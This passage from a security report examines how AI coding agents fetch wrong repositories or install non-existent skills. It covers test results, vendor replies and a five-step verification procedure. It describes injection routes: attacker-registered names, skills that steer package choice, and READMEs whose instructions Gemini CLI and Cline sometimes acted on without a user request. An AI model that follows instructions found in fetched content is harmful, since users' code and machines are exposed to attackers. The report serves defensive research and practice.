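| Cursor CLI | 17 | 6 |
| Windsurf | 20 | 13 |

The ranges cover two tests of the same product. The results come from one repository for which many models made the same mistake, so they don't show how often assistants fetch a wrong repository in general. However, Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the project's README and acted on it without another request from the user, which shows that fetching a wrong repository can be enough to cause harm.

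Searching the web first prevented most errors. In a separate test of Cursor CLI, the agent got 93.4% of addresses right when it had searched and 0.9% when it hadn't. It skipped the search in 32% of the runs that produced an address. Whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request, so a team can't rely on the agent to search.

### Installing the wrong skill

A skill's title on ClawHub can differ from the identifier needed to install it. The skill titled "DuckDuckGo Web Search", for example, has the identifier ddg-web-search. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by title, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials it chose an identifier that no genuine skill used and that an attacker could have registered. The researchers had picked skills with names that were easy to get wrong, so the rate across ClawHub is probably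 lower.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, ran a broader test with 15,000 requests for skill recommendations and 12 combinations of models and agents. Depending on the combination, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names recommended did not exist on any registry or on GitHub. These rates count each name once, so they aren't comparable with the package rates, which count every mention.

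Web search didn't solve the problem here. Many of the invented names described a real capability or borrowed a real product's name, so a search returned plenty of results even when no skill of that name existed. Supplying real skill names through retrieval cut the average rate from 40.8% to 3.2%, but even then the best system named the right skill only about one time in six. The agent has to look up a skill's exact identifier in the marketplace or repository that will supply the skill.

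### Proposed fixes and vendors' replies

Spira and colleagues want assistants to search before every fetch, and suggest building this into the fetching tool so the model can't skip it. They also suggest that platforms reserve the wrong names models are most likely to give, redirect those names to the real projects, and scan new content for hidden commands.

Another proposal is to stop different owners from using the same repository name. This would remove much of the ambiguity, but it would disrupt GitHub, where forks normally keep the original name and thousands of unrelated projects share common names.

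Most companies replied that the problem lay outside their security programmes. GitHub said that letting people create repositories under available names was expected behaviour, and that the risk came from models and agents. Anthropic said the report concerned model errors in other companies' products. OpenAI and Cursor also considered the problem out of scope for a bug bounty. OpenClaw argued that a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it, but that doesn't address users who asked for a different skill from the one installed. NanoClaw, a related assistant, replied that its container had kept the simulated attack away from the rest of the computer, as intended.

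Google filed a bug with its product team but did not promise a fix. Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards. ClawHub accepted that wrong identifiers are a supply-chain risk and was considering reserving some of them and requiring a lookup before installation. It added that the attack would work only if its scans also missed the malicious skill, which is limited reassurance because scanners rarely agree.

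### A procedure for repositories and skills

Until these products change, the team using the agent has to supply the missing checks. It can do so in five steps:

1. Give the agent a full address. For a repository, this means the owner and the name, taken from the project's official site. For a skill, it means the exact identifier and publisher. If the user knows only a title, the agent should look up the address and show it to the user before fetching anything.
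2. Choose a fixed commit. Each commit has a hash that identifies its exact contents, so later changes to the project can't alter what the agent receives.
3. Read the files at that commit, including any scripts, before an agent loads them. Then keep a reviewed copy where the agent can't edit it, with a record of its source and commit.
4. Check every package the files name, using the same questions as for any new dependency.
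5. Review the changes before accepting a newer version.

GitHub's command-line tool supports much of this for skills. GitHub (2026) introduced the "gh skill" commands as a preview in April and warned that it doesn't verify the skills they install. GitHub's *gh-skill-preview* describes how to read a skill and its scripts at a chosen commit without installing anything. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, an install with no version specified takes the latest tagged release or, if there isn't one, the latest commit on the main branch, so the user should specify the commit that the reviewer read. A release tag is less reliable because a maintainer can move it unless the project has made its releases immutable.

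Besides openly malicious commands, the reviewer should look for any instruction about choosing packages, adding package sources or skipping checks that the skill's purpose doesn't justify. In a cloned repository, the reviewer should also read instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which agents load automatically.

A reviewer may not recognise a Neutral Prompting skill by reading it, so Hsu and colleagues recommend testing how a skill changes a model's behaviour. A team can give an agent the same few coding tasks with and without the skill, in an isolated environment, and compare the packages it chooses. If several unfamiliar packages appear only with the skill, the team has good reason to reject it. A small test could still miss a skill that affects only certain tasks.

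The package check must cover commands that download and run a package in one step, such as npx, bunx, "pnpm dlx" and "yarn dlx". A hook that matches only "npm install" would miss them. The reviewer should pin an exact package version in each command and replace any script fetched from the web with a reviewed copy.

Fixed copies don't receive corrections from their source, a weakness that Seddik measured. Seddik therefore recommends distributing skills as references to a particular version. A team that keeps its own copies can get a similar benefit by regularly comparing the recorded commit with the source. "gh skill update" can detect changes at the source, but it skips pinned skills, so someone has to check those separately. Its "--all" option installs updates without asking, so an agent shouldn't be allowed to use it.
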